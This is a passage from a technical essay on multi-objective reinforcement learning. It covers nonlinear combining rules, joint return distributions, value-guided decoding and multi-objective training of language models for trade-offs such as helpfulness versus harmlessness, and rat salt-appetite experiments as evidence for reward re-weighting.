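A minimum compares parcels directly with tips, so its result depends on the units used for each. Suppose the robot can also take a route worth (7, 4). Its minimum is 4, so B wins with 5. If the owner now records tips in units half as large, the tip figures double. B becomes (5, 10) and the other route becomes (7, 8), so the other route wins by 7 to 5, although nothing about the deliveries has changed.

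In the box task, when Smith and colleagues multiplied the safety reward by 10, soft maximin's score after learning rose from 4.36 to 40, the same as the threshold method's. When they divided the safety reward by 10, the score fell to −4. They had designed the transformation for values between about −3 and 3, but the values in these tasks varied much more widely.

The threshold has a similar weakness. In the box task, rescaling the performance reward did not change the final score, but dividing the safety reward by 100 lowered it from 40 to −4 because the threshold did not suit the new scale.

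The researchers suggested multiplying each entry by a scaling factor before the transformation. These factors are again weights that someone has to choose. A designer who uses minimums or soft maximin therefore still has to decide how much of one component is equivalent to a given amount of another. A strict priority order avoids this decision because it allows no trade-offs between components.

### What a vector of averages hides

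Each entry in a value vector is an average. Suppose one plan always yields (5, 5), while another yields (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability. Both have the value vector (5, 5), so any rule that uses only the vector ranks them equally, even though the second plan always yields zero in one component.

There are therefore two ways to apply a nonlinear rule u, which researchers call a utility function in this context. The utility of the expected return, or scalarized expected return, is u(E[G]). It averages the outcomes and then applies the rule. The expected utility of the return, or expected scalarized return, is E[u(G)]. It applies the rule to each possible outcome and then averages the results. For a weighted sum the two are equal, but for a minimum they can differ greatly:

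| Plan | Average outcome | Minimum of the average | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| (10, 10) or (0, 0) | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Always (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

An owner who runs the robot every day and cares about monthly totals can use the utility of the expected return, because good and bad days roughly cancel out. Someone who needs each outcome to be acceptable on its own, such as a patient who will have a treatment once, should use the expected utility. The choice of criterion can reverse a preference. In the table, the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores higher than a certain (4, 4) on the utility of the expected return, 5 to 4, but lower on the expected utility, 0 to 4.

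A safety check that applies a threshold to the averages in a value vector may not distinguish a small chance of severe damage from certain minor damage. A 1 percent chance of damage worth −100 and a certain scratch worth −1 both average −1, so a threshold of −2 would accept both.

Soft maximin has the same problem, although the paper's title includes "risk averse". It transforms the agent's value estimates, which are already averages, so the coin toss scores 3.58, the same as a certain (5, 5). Its expected utility under the same transformation is only 2.40. In the discussion below their essay, Smith and colleagues considered transforming the reward at every step instead. This is more cautious, because bad moments no longer average out over time, but it makes the agent learn more slowly. Transforming each reward doesn't give the expected utility of the whole return either. If the robot delivers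 a parcel on one step and receives the tip on the next, the minimum is 0 on both steps, although the rewards add up to (1, 1).

### Learning the joint distribution of returns

To calculate an expected minimum, an agent needs to know which amounts of parcels and tips occur together. The table's two gambles show why. In both, the robot delivers 10 parcels half the time and none otherwise, and the same is true of tips. Separate distributions for parcels and tips would be identical for the two gambles, yet one has an expected minimum of 0 and the other of 5. The agent needs the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination. (Separate distributions are enough for soft maximin, because it transforms each component by itself and then adds.)

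Lee and Kosorok (2024), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with High Dimensional Reward*, described a method that learns this distribution. It divides the space of possible returns into equal boxes and stores, for each state, the probability that the return will fall into each box. For a fixed policy, it updates the probabilities for a state s as follows:

1. It takes the policy's action and uses a model learned from past data to obtain a next state s′ and a vector of rewards r.
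2. It draws one possible future return, z′, from the distribution currently stored for s′.
3. It calculates r + γz′, which is one possible return from s.
4. It repeats this many times and sets the probability of each box to the share of results that fall into it.

This is temporal-difference learning with whole outcomes instead of averages. Each draw is a complete vector, so the method preserves which amounts occur together. Lee and Kosorok proved that repeated updates bring the estimated distribution closer and closer to the true one.

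The user can then apply any utility function to the result. In one of their examples, a cancer treatment, the utility could be the median reduction in the tumour plus a bonus for the probability that nerve damage stays below a set limit. A value vector doesn't contain enough information to calculate this utility.

The number of boxes rises steeply with the number of components. With 20 intervals for each, two components need 400 boxes per state and five need 3.2 million. Byrnes's estimate that extra values add only a few percent to the computation applies to averages, not to joint distributions stored in this way.

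### Why past reward has to enter the state

Temporal-difference learning works for each entry of a value vector because returns add up step by step. The minimum across entries doesn't add up this way, because the minimum of a sum is not generally the sum of the minimums.

Suppose the robot has delivered 5 parcels in the morning and received no tips. In the afternoon it can do errands, which yield (0, 5) in parcels and tips, or a mixed round, which yields (1, 1). With equal weights, it chooses the errands, by 5 to 2, and finishes the day with (5, 5). The owner then switches from the sum to the minimum. If the robot applies the minimum only to the afternoon's rewards, the errands score 0 and the mixed round scores 1, so it chooses the mixed round. It finishes the day with (6, 1), a minimum of 1, whereas the errands would have given a minimum of 5.

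In this example, the agent does worse than its old policy even though its value estimates are exact. This can't happen when only the weights change, so Byrnes's nonlinear option is riskier than re-weighting.

The remedy is to include past reward in the state. If the robot adds the morning's (5, 0) to each option before taking the minimum, the errands score 5 and the mixed round scores 1. After a morning worth (0, 5) instead, the errands would lead to (0, 10) and the mixed round to (1, 6), so the mixed round would be better, even though the robot is in the same place with the same options.

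Roijers and colleagues warn that this can greatly increase the number of states. If the robot distinguishes 20 levels of parcels and 20 of tips, it has 400 times as many states. Smith and colleagues gave their foraging agents a running total of past reward for each component, with older rewards counting for less. The totals did not improve results in the four safety tasks, so Smith and colleagues left them out of those tasks.

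### Is a vector more than a complicated single objective?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that maximizing reward is enough to produce every ability associated with intelligence, and that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues disagreed in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). Weighted sums can't select certain balanced outcomes, such as (4, 4) in the example above, and no single number can represent a strict priority order. An agent that observes only the total also can't learn about goals it might have later. A shorter version, *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023), concludes that reducing a vector to a single number "inevitably limits some capabilities of the agent".

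In the discussion of *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Byrnes asked whether multi-objective RL could equally be called single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. If V is the value vector and S is the rule that combines its entries, one could say the agent maximizes S(V).

For an agent whose rule never changes, he is largely right. A single number can express goals that a weighted sum cannot. A designer could give the robot no reward during the day and then, in the evening, a reward equal to the lower of its two totals. As long as the state includes the totals so far, an ordinary agent that maximizes this reward also maximizes the expected minimum, and it would choose (4, 4). A single number can even reproduce a strict priority order if the possible outcomes are limited. If parcels and tips are whole numbers between 0 and 999, the score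 1,000 × tips + parcels always puts tips first. The objection holds when values can vary continuously.

The utility of the expected return is an exception. If the only plans are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), tossing a coin between the first two gives an average of (5, 5), which has the highest possible minimum. No single reward can make the coin toss better than both of those plans, because its expected reward is the average of theirs, and an average is never more than the larger value. Roijers and colleagues note that problems with nonlinear rules may require random policies, whereas an ordinary problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy.

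Byrnes answered his own question by saying that people can inspect V, and that they can change S while the agent is running. He thought a single objective function could not provide either, however complicated it was. Both depend on information that is lost when the values are added into a total.

Smith and colleagues replied that calling their method single-objective was a matter of semantics, but they preferred not to because it combines the values when the agent chooses an action, not when it receives reward or learns. They added that an agent with a strict priority order never combines its objectives. One could also mix the approaches by ranking safety objectives above performance objectives and using a soft maximin within each group.

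Inspecting the values is more useful under some combining rules than others. Under a minimum, the differences between two options' entries no longer add up to the difference in their scores, so a reward difference explanation doesn't work as before. The reader has to find each option's lowest entry instead. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially, so it isn't clear that more objectives make an agent easier to predict.

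Vamplew and colleagues share Byrnes's interest in explanation and adjustment but propose a different design. Their agent learns a set of policies that covers all possible utility functions and uses the one that suits the current function. An overseer reviews the results and can change the utility function, after which the agent selects another policy. The rapid adaptation they claim for vector rewards therefore comes from having policies ready for other goals, whereas Byrnes's agent would have only one policy.

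## The same choice in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible token. The reward usually comes at the end. Developers score each finished answer with a reward model, a separate network that predicts how people would rate it.

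Developers often want a model to have several attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and use a reward model for each. These two conflict when someone asks for dangerous advice, because a refusal is harmless but unhelpful. Ordinary training adds up the scores with fixed weights, so the resulting model has one fixed trade-off. To make the trade-off adjustable, developers can either learn a value estimate for each attribute and use the estimates to steer a frozen model, or train the model itself to follow different weightings of the scores.

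### Value-guided decoding

Decoding is the process of choosing tokens from a model's probabilities. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a separate scorer that reads an unfinished answer and predicts the reward of the finished one, assuming that the frozen model writes the rest. With one scorer per attribute, the probability of choosing token z after the text s is

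π(z|s) ∝ p(z|s) · exp(w₁V₁(s, z) + … + wₘVₘ(s, z))

Here p is the frozen model's probability, Vᵢ is the predicted reward for attribute i if the model writes z next, and wᵢ is that attribute's weight. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. All the values are for the same policy, the frozen model, so together they form a value vector.

Suppose a user asks a question that could be innocent or dangerous. The frozen model would begin its answer with "Sure" with a probability of 0.8 and with "Sorry" with a probability of 0.2. In helpfulness and harmlessness, "Sure" has a value of (1, 0) and "Sorry" has a value of (0, 2). If both weights are 1, the scores are 0.8 × e¹ = 2.17 and 0.2 × e² = 1.48, which rescale to 0.60 and 0.40. Other weights give other probabilities:

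| Weights on helpfulness and harmlessness | "Sure" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Doubling the weight on harmlessness makes "Sorry" the likely opening. Halving both weights keeps their ratio the same but moves the probabilities back towards the frozen model's. The delivery robot's choices depended only on the ratio of its weights, but here the overall size of the weights determines how far the text departs from what the frozen model would have written.

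The exponential comes from maximizing the expected value of the next token minus a penalty for departing from the frozen model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π/p). Without it, the method would always choose the highest-scoring token, and the text could degenerate. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another gains nothing, so the weighted value minus ln(π/p) must be the same for every token. Solving for π gives the formula above.

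Mudgal and colleagues trained scorers in two ways. In the simpler one, the frozen model generates many answers, and the scorer learns to predict each answer's final reward from every unfinished version of it. The other uses a temporal-difference update, whose target is the average of the scorer's own values for the possible next tokens. This method can also learn from answers the frozen model didn't generate.

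Scoring individual tokens did little to improve helpfulness and harmlessness, which this experiment treated as a single reward. Scoring longer stretches worked much better. The frozen model wrote several continuations of a fixed length, and the scorer picked one before the model went on. In a separate test that rewarded long answers, choosing among six continuations at a time did about as well as writing 50 complete answers and keeping the best.

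Mudgal and colleagues also combined a scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness with a scorer for length. The first scorer alone improved answers but also made them longer. Adding the length scorer with a negative weight kept the length unchanged, but some of the improvement in quality was lost. Neither scorer needed retraining, and both also worked on a different language model from the one they were trained on.

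### Later methods of value guidance

Values learned under the frozen model underrate good answers that that model is unlikely to finish. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by training value models in rounds. In the first round, the frozen model writes a tree of answers that branch at random points. Each finished answer gets its reward as a score, and each unfinished one gets the average score of the answers that continue it. A small value model learns these averages. In the next round, the language model writes new answers guided by that value model, which then learns from them. The helpfulness value model for a 7-billion-parameter language model went through four rounds.

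Each attribute has its own training rounds, in which the guided model pursues that attribute alone. After the first round, the values therefore no longer predict outcomes under the same policy. The helpfulness value predicts how helpful the answer would be if the model pursued only helpfulness from then on, and the harmlessness value predicts how harmless it would be if the model pursued only harmlessness.

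Adding such values can cause the same error that occurs with separate Q-learners. An opening that could lead to either a very helpful answer or a very harmless one gets credit for both. Carleton and colleagues derived their sum from a formula that is exact when a model chooses a whole answer at once, but applied it to single tokens.

Despite this, in tests with versions of Llama 2, the method's trade-offs between pairs of attributes were as good as or better than those of models trained separately for each weighting. However, Carleton and colleagues kept adding rounds until their method scored higher than the alternatives on the test prompts, which biases the comparison in its favour.

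Other methods replace the value models with token-level reward models, whose reward for an answer is the sum of the log probabilities they give to its tokens. GenARM trained one for each attribute and added their outputs. *PARM* (2025) replaced these with a single model that takes the attribute weights as an input, which reduces the compute needed for decoding. *UniARM* (2026) builds on this approach, while *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) still uses a separate token-level model for each objective. A model that takes the attribute weights as an input gives one combined score, so a user can no longer see how much each attribute contributed.

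*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one value function per attribute, all defined under the frozen model, and requires no weights from the user. At each decoding step, the method solves a game in which an opponent chooses the weights that make the result score worst. This favours the attribute that is doing badly, much as taking the minimum across attributes would.

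*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) lets the user replace both the scorers and the rule that combines them while the system is running. Across different weightings of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it scored 0.797 on a measure of balance, compared with 0.750 for the best of the other decoding methods. Changing the objectives took 0.05 milliseconds. That is close to the immediate steering Byrnes wanted, although the figure excludes the extra work of scoring text.

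### Averaging models and training them on weights

The most direct approach on the policy side is to train a separate language model for every weighting a user might want. *Rewarded soups* (2023) reduced this to one model per attribute. All the models start from the same parameters, and each learns to maximize the reward for its attribute. To get a compromise, a developer averages their parameters using the user's weights. If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful model and 0.6 in the harmless one, it becomes 0.4 when both attributes count equally. Multi-objective decoding (Shi et al., 2024) keeps the models separate and combines their probabilities for each next token.

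In both cases, nobody trains a model on the compromise itself. *Which Preferences to Train On?* criticizes both methods for this and instead trains one model on many weightings, each stated in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training mostly on balanced weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with hardly any range of trade-offs. Training mostly on extreme weights restored that range. A developer can't know in advance which weights will be difficult, so the paper's method, MAESTRO, keeps shifting training towards the weights under which the current model scores worst.

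The training took 8.95 GPU-hours, less than half as many as any alternative and about a tenth as many as training a model for each weighting. Since its trade-offs were at least comparable to those of the alternatives, this is strong evidence against Byrnes's estimate of a several-fold increase in compute, at least for attributes of the same kind of text.

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, put the weights into the model's parameters instead of its prompt. A low-rank adapter is a small addition to a network, made of two thin matrices A and B whose product is added to a layer's existing parameters. Their method, LambdaMix, trains one adapter per attribute over a frozen model with parameters W₀:

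W(w) = W₀ + c(w₁B₁A₁ + … + wₘBₘAₘ)

where c is a constant. During training, the method draws a set of weights, mixes the adapters accordingly, generates answers, and uses the same weights to combine the rewards. Every adapter can therefore learn from every attribute. In a rewarded soup, by contrast, the models first meet when the developer averages them.

The table compares LambdaMix with a prompt-conditioned model on helpfulness and harmlessness. Both used Qwen3.5-9B as their base model and were tested at eleven weightings. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest average scores, and a reversal is a step at which raising an attribute's weight lowered that attribute's score.

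| | LambdaMix | Prompt conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.8735 | 0.7760 |
| Range of helpfulness | 1.931 | 0.300 |
| Range of harmlessness | 1.982 | 0.379 |
| Reversals | 1 | 5 |

With equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness. The better set of models trained for fixed weights scored 5.040 and 7.747 with the same weights. On one of the four base models, Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes requests among separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix.

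These results suggest that prompts are a poor way to convey weights, which seems to contradict MAESTRO's success. The difference may come from the weightings used for training, since the prompt-conditioned model in the LambdaMix experiment came from an older method, but neither paper tests the other's method.

### Training without a critic

LambdaMix learns by a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method for language models. Unlike PPO, GRPO has no critic. It generates a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

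A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A is the advantage of an answer with reward r.

A developer who trains with several rewards in this way can record every attribute's score for each finished answer, but no part of the system predicts those scores for an unfinished one, so there is no value vector to inspect or re-weight. Every token in an answer also gets the same advantage, so the training signal doesn't show which sentence made the answer harmful. A developer who wants predictions for unfinished answers has to train a separate scorer, as in controlled decoding. Mudgal and colleagues showed that such a scorer can work on a fine-tuned model that it had not been trained on.

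MAESTRO uses PPO and calculates a separate advantage for each attribute, which requires a value estimate for each one. The finished model doesn't use these estimates when it writes answers, but a developer could keep the critic that produces them for inspection.

### Normalizing the rewards separately

When there are several rewards, GRPO users commonly add them up before comparing answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *GDPO* that this discards information. Suppose a prompt has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same because the standard deviation doubles along with the gap between the totals.

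GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward, then takes their weighted sum. In the first case, the advantages remain −0.71 and +0.71. In the second, they become −1.41 and +1.41, so the model learns more from an answer that satisfies both requirements. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

*BalCapRL*, a 2026 paper on image captions, proves that separate normalization can also distinguish answers with equal totals. For example, suppose four answers earn (1, 1, 0, 0) for one attribute and (0, 0, 1, 0) for another. The first three have the same total, but under separate normalization the third gets an advantage of 0.63 and the first two get 0.37 each, because fewer answers earned the second reward. This does not always work. Liu and colleagues claim non-zero advantages for three answers with rewards of (1, 1,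 0) and (0, 0, 1), but with equal weights the two sets of normalized rewards are opposites and cancel out.

*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, gives another reason to use GDPO. If rewards are added before they are normalized, those that vary most can dominate. Suppose two answers score 0 and 10 on helpfulness, and 1 and 0 on harmlessness. The totals are 1 and 10, so GRPO favours the second answer as strongly as if harmlessness weren't scored. With separate normalization and equal weights, the two attributes cancel out.

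Whether separate normalization is an improvement depends on what the reward scales mean. If the units are arbitrary, it keeps them from determining the outcome. If the designer meant a gain of 10 to outweigh a loss of 1, it overrides that choice, which is why Munn and colleagues avoided it for their robots. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that their training may not optimize any fixed weighted sum of the original rewards. Separate normalization nevertheless raised LambdaMix's hypervolume on helpfulness and harmlessness for all four base models, in one case from 0.8481 to 0.8735.

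Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on two models that learned to call software tools. The smaller model averaged 32.8 percent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7 percent of its answers correctly with GDPO, compared with 76.3 percent with GRPO. The larger model averaged 40.9 percent accuracy with GDPO and 39.2 percent with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation did not help, and the smaller model then never learned the format.

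In a second test, models had to solve mathematical problems within 4,000 tokens. Before this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.8 percent of the problems from a competition called AIME, but 91.5 percent of its answers were too long. GRPO reduced the share of overlong answers to 10.8 percent, while accuracy fell to 23.1 percent. GDPO reduced it to 6.5 percent and kept accuracy at 29.4 percent. But a model with 7 billion parameters was slightly more accurate with GRPO on two of the five sets of problems, though GDPO produced fewer overlong answers on all five.

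The weights had surprisingly little effect in this test. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. Staying short is much easier than being correct, so the models learned it first almost regardless of its weight. Liu and colleagues got better results by rewarding short answers only if they were also correct. With this rule and GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Under this rule, lowering the weight on length also loosened the limit more predictably.

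### Comparing cost and range

The approaches differ in how much training they require and how much computation they use per token. In the table, m is the number of attributes.

| Approach | What the developer trains | Work per token | Separate information about each attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per weighting | A model for every weighting | One pass through a model | None |
| Rewarded soups | m models | One pass | None |
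| Multi-objective decoding | m models | m passes | Each model's token probabilities |
| MAESTRO | One model | One pass | None while writing |
| LambdaMix | m adapters, trained together | One pass | None |
| PARM | One scorer | One pass each through the model and the scorer | None, only a combined score |
| MAVIS | m small value models | One pass, plus 40 values per attribute | A value for each candidate token |

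Value guidance requires the most computation while the model is generating text. MAVIS scores the frozen model's 40 most likely tokens with every value model, so two attributes require 80 values per generated token. Tokens outside those 40 can't be chosen, whatever the weights. The value models are small and can run in parallel. Carleton and colleagues also trained one network with an output for each attribute to imitate three value models, an arrangement much like SAC-D's critic. The network was less accurate than the three models, but using it still earned a higher combined reward than a rewarded soup at five of six weightings.

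Its training takes about as much GPU time as training a full model for each attribute. For a language model with 13 billion parameters and two attributes, collecting data and training the value models took around 19.3 GPU-hours, compared with just under 17 for training the full models.

A rewarded soup needs only one forward pass per token, but it can't serve users with different reward weights in the same batch, because each set of reward weights has its own averaged parameters. A model that takes the reward weights from the prompt can serve these users together.

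Carleton and colleagues compare answers from the two sides most directly. They weighted helpfulness and harmlessness equally and had a larger language model judge pairs of answers to 100 prompts, showing each pair in both orders. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, MAVIS won 67.5 percent of its comparisons with a rewarded soup, 56.5 percent with multi-objective decoding, and only 35.5 percent with a prompt-conditioned model. With a 13-billion-parameter base model, it won 62 percent of its comparisons with the prompt-conditioned model. On another base model, it won 52 percent against PARM, which is close to a tie given so few prompts.

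A model's results at a single setting don't show how far users can adjust it. The prompt-conditioned models in this study sometimes matched or exceeded the best trade-offs of MAVIS, but they responded much less to changes in the weights. For some pairs of attributes, however, the researchers also chose a different overall guidance strength for each weighting of MAVIS, so its adjustments didn't depend on the weights alone. *MATO* (2026) likewise found that putting weights in the prompt of a model not trained to follow them gave an uneven set of trade-offs, while trained methods, including multi-objective decoding, gave smooth ones. LambdaMix has the widest measured range of the weight-conditioned models in its own comparison, which included no value-guided method.

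*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that the two approaches can work together. It combines training for several objectives with decoding guided by a process reward model, which scores an answer step by step. On an untrained base model, guidance for one objective improved performance on that objective and left performance on the others close to their original levels.

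### What a user can inspect

Value-guided decoding allows an exact reward difference explanation. Taking logarithms turns its multiplication into addition, so each reason for preferring one token to another becomes a term in a sum. In the example with equal weights, the terms for "Sorry" over "Sure" are −1 for helpfulness, +2 for harmlessness and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 from the frozen model's probabilities. They total −0.39, which corresponds to the probability of 0.40 for "Sorry". Doubling the weight on harmlessness raises its term to +4 and the total to +1.61, which corresponds to a probability of 0.83.

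The third number, which comes from the frozen model, has no counterpart in the delivery robot's explanation. It counts most against "Sorry", and it can't be broken down by attribute. The frozen model was trained before anyone attached the scorers, and why it favors "Sure" is as opaque as in any other language model. When the scorers' weights are small, this unexplained part determines most of the text.

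The explained part is only as good as the scorers. Mudgal and colleagues tested their scorers on picking which of two complete answers people had judged better. The scorers chose correctly on about 63 percent of new examples, compared with 71 percent for the reward model and 50 percent for guessing. Mudgal and colleagues described good performance on this test as necessary but not sufficient for relying on a scorer. Predicting an answer's quality from its first word should be harder than judging a complete answer.

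## Evidence from animal and human learning

Byrnes called humans our one current example of a general intelligence, so it matters to his argument whether the brain uses anything like a value vector. In January 2021 he thought it didn't, and complained in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* that brains, like AI systems, reduce everything to "higher value" or "lower value". In August 2021 he added a note to the post that the brain does "more-or-less exactly" what he had proposed. This was one of his two reasons for believing that the scheme could work in a powerful AGI, along with the machine learning research that commenters had shown him.

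### Byrnes's model of the brain

In Byrnes's model, parts of the cortex propose a thought or a plan. Other regions then score it on dozens to hundreds of genetically fixed criteria, such as how much salt the plan would lead the person to eat, or whether it calls for salivating, laughing or releasing a stress hormone. The scores go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain, which combine them by a largely innate rule. The rule also depends on the state of the body, so a plan that involves eating scores higher when the person is hungry. The result returns to the cortex as a dopamine signal that strengthens or suppresses the plan. When a plan scores high for food and no food arrives, the brainstem sends a correction to the predictor that gave the score.

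Like the proposal, this has many learned predictions, a fixed rule for combining them and a single signal that trains the proposer. But most of the scores predict sensations and bodily reactions, which need not be components of the reward, and one predicts the overall verdict, much as an ordinary critic would. "More-or-less exactly" therefore overstates the similarity.

Byrnes presented the model as a hypothesis, and he marked two related ideas in the original post as speculative. The first was that the two jobs of reward take place in different parts of the brain, with the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in selecting actions, computing values and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learning what to propose. The second was that the brain's value calculation is about 99 percent a memorized lookup table, so extra reward components would only add columns to it. His biological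 argument about resources depends on the first idea. If the basal ganglia store the values, he reasoned, twenty values should need only slightly more resources than one, because the relevant part has perhaps a hundredth of the neocortex's volume.

### Rats that had never needed salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a learned dislike can reverse without new learning. They trained 12 rats using metal levers that made a distinctive sound as they slid out of the wall. After one lever appeared, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever predicted sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

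After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of severe sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared without any solution, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good. They approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and began sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. When their sodium levels had recovered, the attraction partly reversed, again before they had tasted the solution in that state.

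Ordinary temporal-difference learning can't produce this result. An agent with a single value estimate would have learned a negative value for the salt lever and would keep avoiding the lever until it had tasted the salt and found it pleasant.

The effect may not extend to all of an animal's behavior. In earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats did not take actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue can become attractive in itself, whereas decisions about actions rely on memories of how good the outcome was. Other studies found that deprived rats immediately pressed a salt-paired lever more often, so the evidence on actions is mixed. Actions matter more than attraction to cues for Byrnes's purposes, because he wants new weights to change an agent's plans.

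### Reward bases

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explained the rats' behaviour with what is essentially a value vector. The components, called reward bases, are types of reward such as food, water or salt. The animal learns a separate estimate Vᵢ for each type and applies its current needs, mᵢ, as weights only when it evaluates a situation x:

V(x) = Σᵢ mᵢVᵢ(x)

Suppose the salt lever predicts one unit of salt and no sugar, and the sugar lever predicts one unit of sugar and no salt. A rat with plenty of sodium has a weight of −1 on salt and +1 on sugar, so the salt lever is worth −1. If sodium deficiency changes the weight on salt to +1, the salt lever is immediately worth +1. The sugar lever is worth +1 throughout, which matches the rats' unchanged behaviour towards it.

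Millidge and colleagues suggest that the brain could set the new weight in proportion to the ideal level of a substance minus its current level. The weight is then negative when the body has too much salt and positive when it has too little, even if the rat has never been short of salt before.

Their simulation reproduced the rats' behaviour, but it is a weak test of whether rats use re-weighting. The researchers assumed an innate salt component and scaled the estimated values to match the observed amount of approach, so the simulation shows only that re-weighting is sufficient to explain the result.

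A second test of the model used dopamine measurements from an earlier experiment. Rats had learned that one lever usually brought food and another sugar, and researchers then let them have their fill of one of these rewards. The dopamine response to that reward's lever was lower on the first trial, before the rats had received the reward again. The model produces this drop because the lower need immediately reduces the weighted prediction, although Millidge and colleagues chose the weights to fit the data.

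Matching other findings required giving up some of the model's flexibility. Fish that first encountered a stimulus while hungry later chose it more often than an equally good one they had encountered while full. Animals therefore seem to learn less about rewards they don't currently need. In the revised model, need also scales learning, so an animal with no need for a reward learns nothing about it. An artificial critic doesn't have this restriction, so a designer can train an output even when its weight is zero.

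Millidge and colleagues write that an animal with reward bases can instantly work out the optimal values for new needs. Their derivation supports only a weaker claim, because it averages over future rewards under one policy. It would give the delivery robot the same outdated estimate of 2 parcels for driving to A. The salt experiment could not reveal this problem because it tested the easiest case for re-weighting. The solution flowed into the rats' mouths whatever they did, so the expected amount of salt was the same under every policy.

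Millidge and colleagues also ran a harder simulation, in which an agent moved around a room of 36 squares with three objects, and they repeatedly changed which object was valuable. The agent with reward bases adapted much better than one with a single value, but it still needed some retraining after each change. The researchers attributed the need for retraining to inaccurate estimates after limited experience. The estimates' dependence on the previous policy may also have contributed.

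### Other explanations of the salt experiment

A rat might instead plan, by remembering that the lever comes before an intensely salty taste and judging that taste by its present needs. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that psychologists use the speed of adaptation to tell whether a mouse has such a model of its surroundings. If the reward at the end of a maze changes, a mouse without a model has to reach the end several times before it changes its route. Reward bases weaken this test, because an animal could also switch quickly by re-weighting stored totals. In the salt experiment, the salt directly followed the lever, so planning and re-weighting predict the same behaviour.

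Millidge and colleagues favour re-weighting partly because fruit flies adapt their behaviour to their needs without a cortex, which planning is thought to require. But they do not deny that mammals also plan. Robinson and Berridge examined the brains of separate rats for a protein that marks recent neural activity. The combination of salt lever and salt deficiency produced the largest increase in the nucleus accumbens, part of the basal ganglia. Activity also rose in part of the prefrontal cortex, so the results don't rule out a contribution from planning.

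Robinson and Berridge explain the result with the model in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). Incentive salience is a cue's power to attract an animal and make it want the reward. In this model, the animal's bodily state acts directly on the cue's learned value through a factor κ (kappa). The version Robinson and Berridge use adds the logarithm of κ to the learned value. When κ is 1, the logarithm is zero and the lever stays repulsive, but a large enough κ makes the total positive. However, if κ raised the value of every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would have become attractive too. The change must be specific to salt, so the rat must have stored information about what each lever predicts. Robinson and Berridge accept this and call the stored information a sensory memory of saltiness. Both their account and the reward bases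 model therefore require more than a single learned value.

Bodily needs also change the reward itself. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the activity of rats' dopamine neurons fell below normal when the rats tasted salt. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* explains such responses by giving an ordinary reinforcement learning agent a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state. Millidge and colleagues object that models of this type learn only one overall value, so the models can explain why salt tastes good to a deprived rat, but not why the rat approaches the lever before tasting any.

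### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

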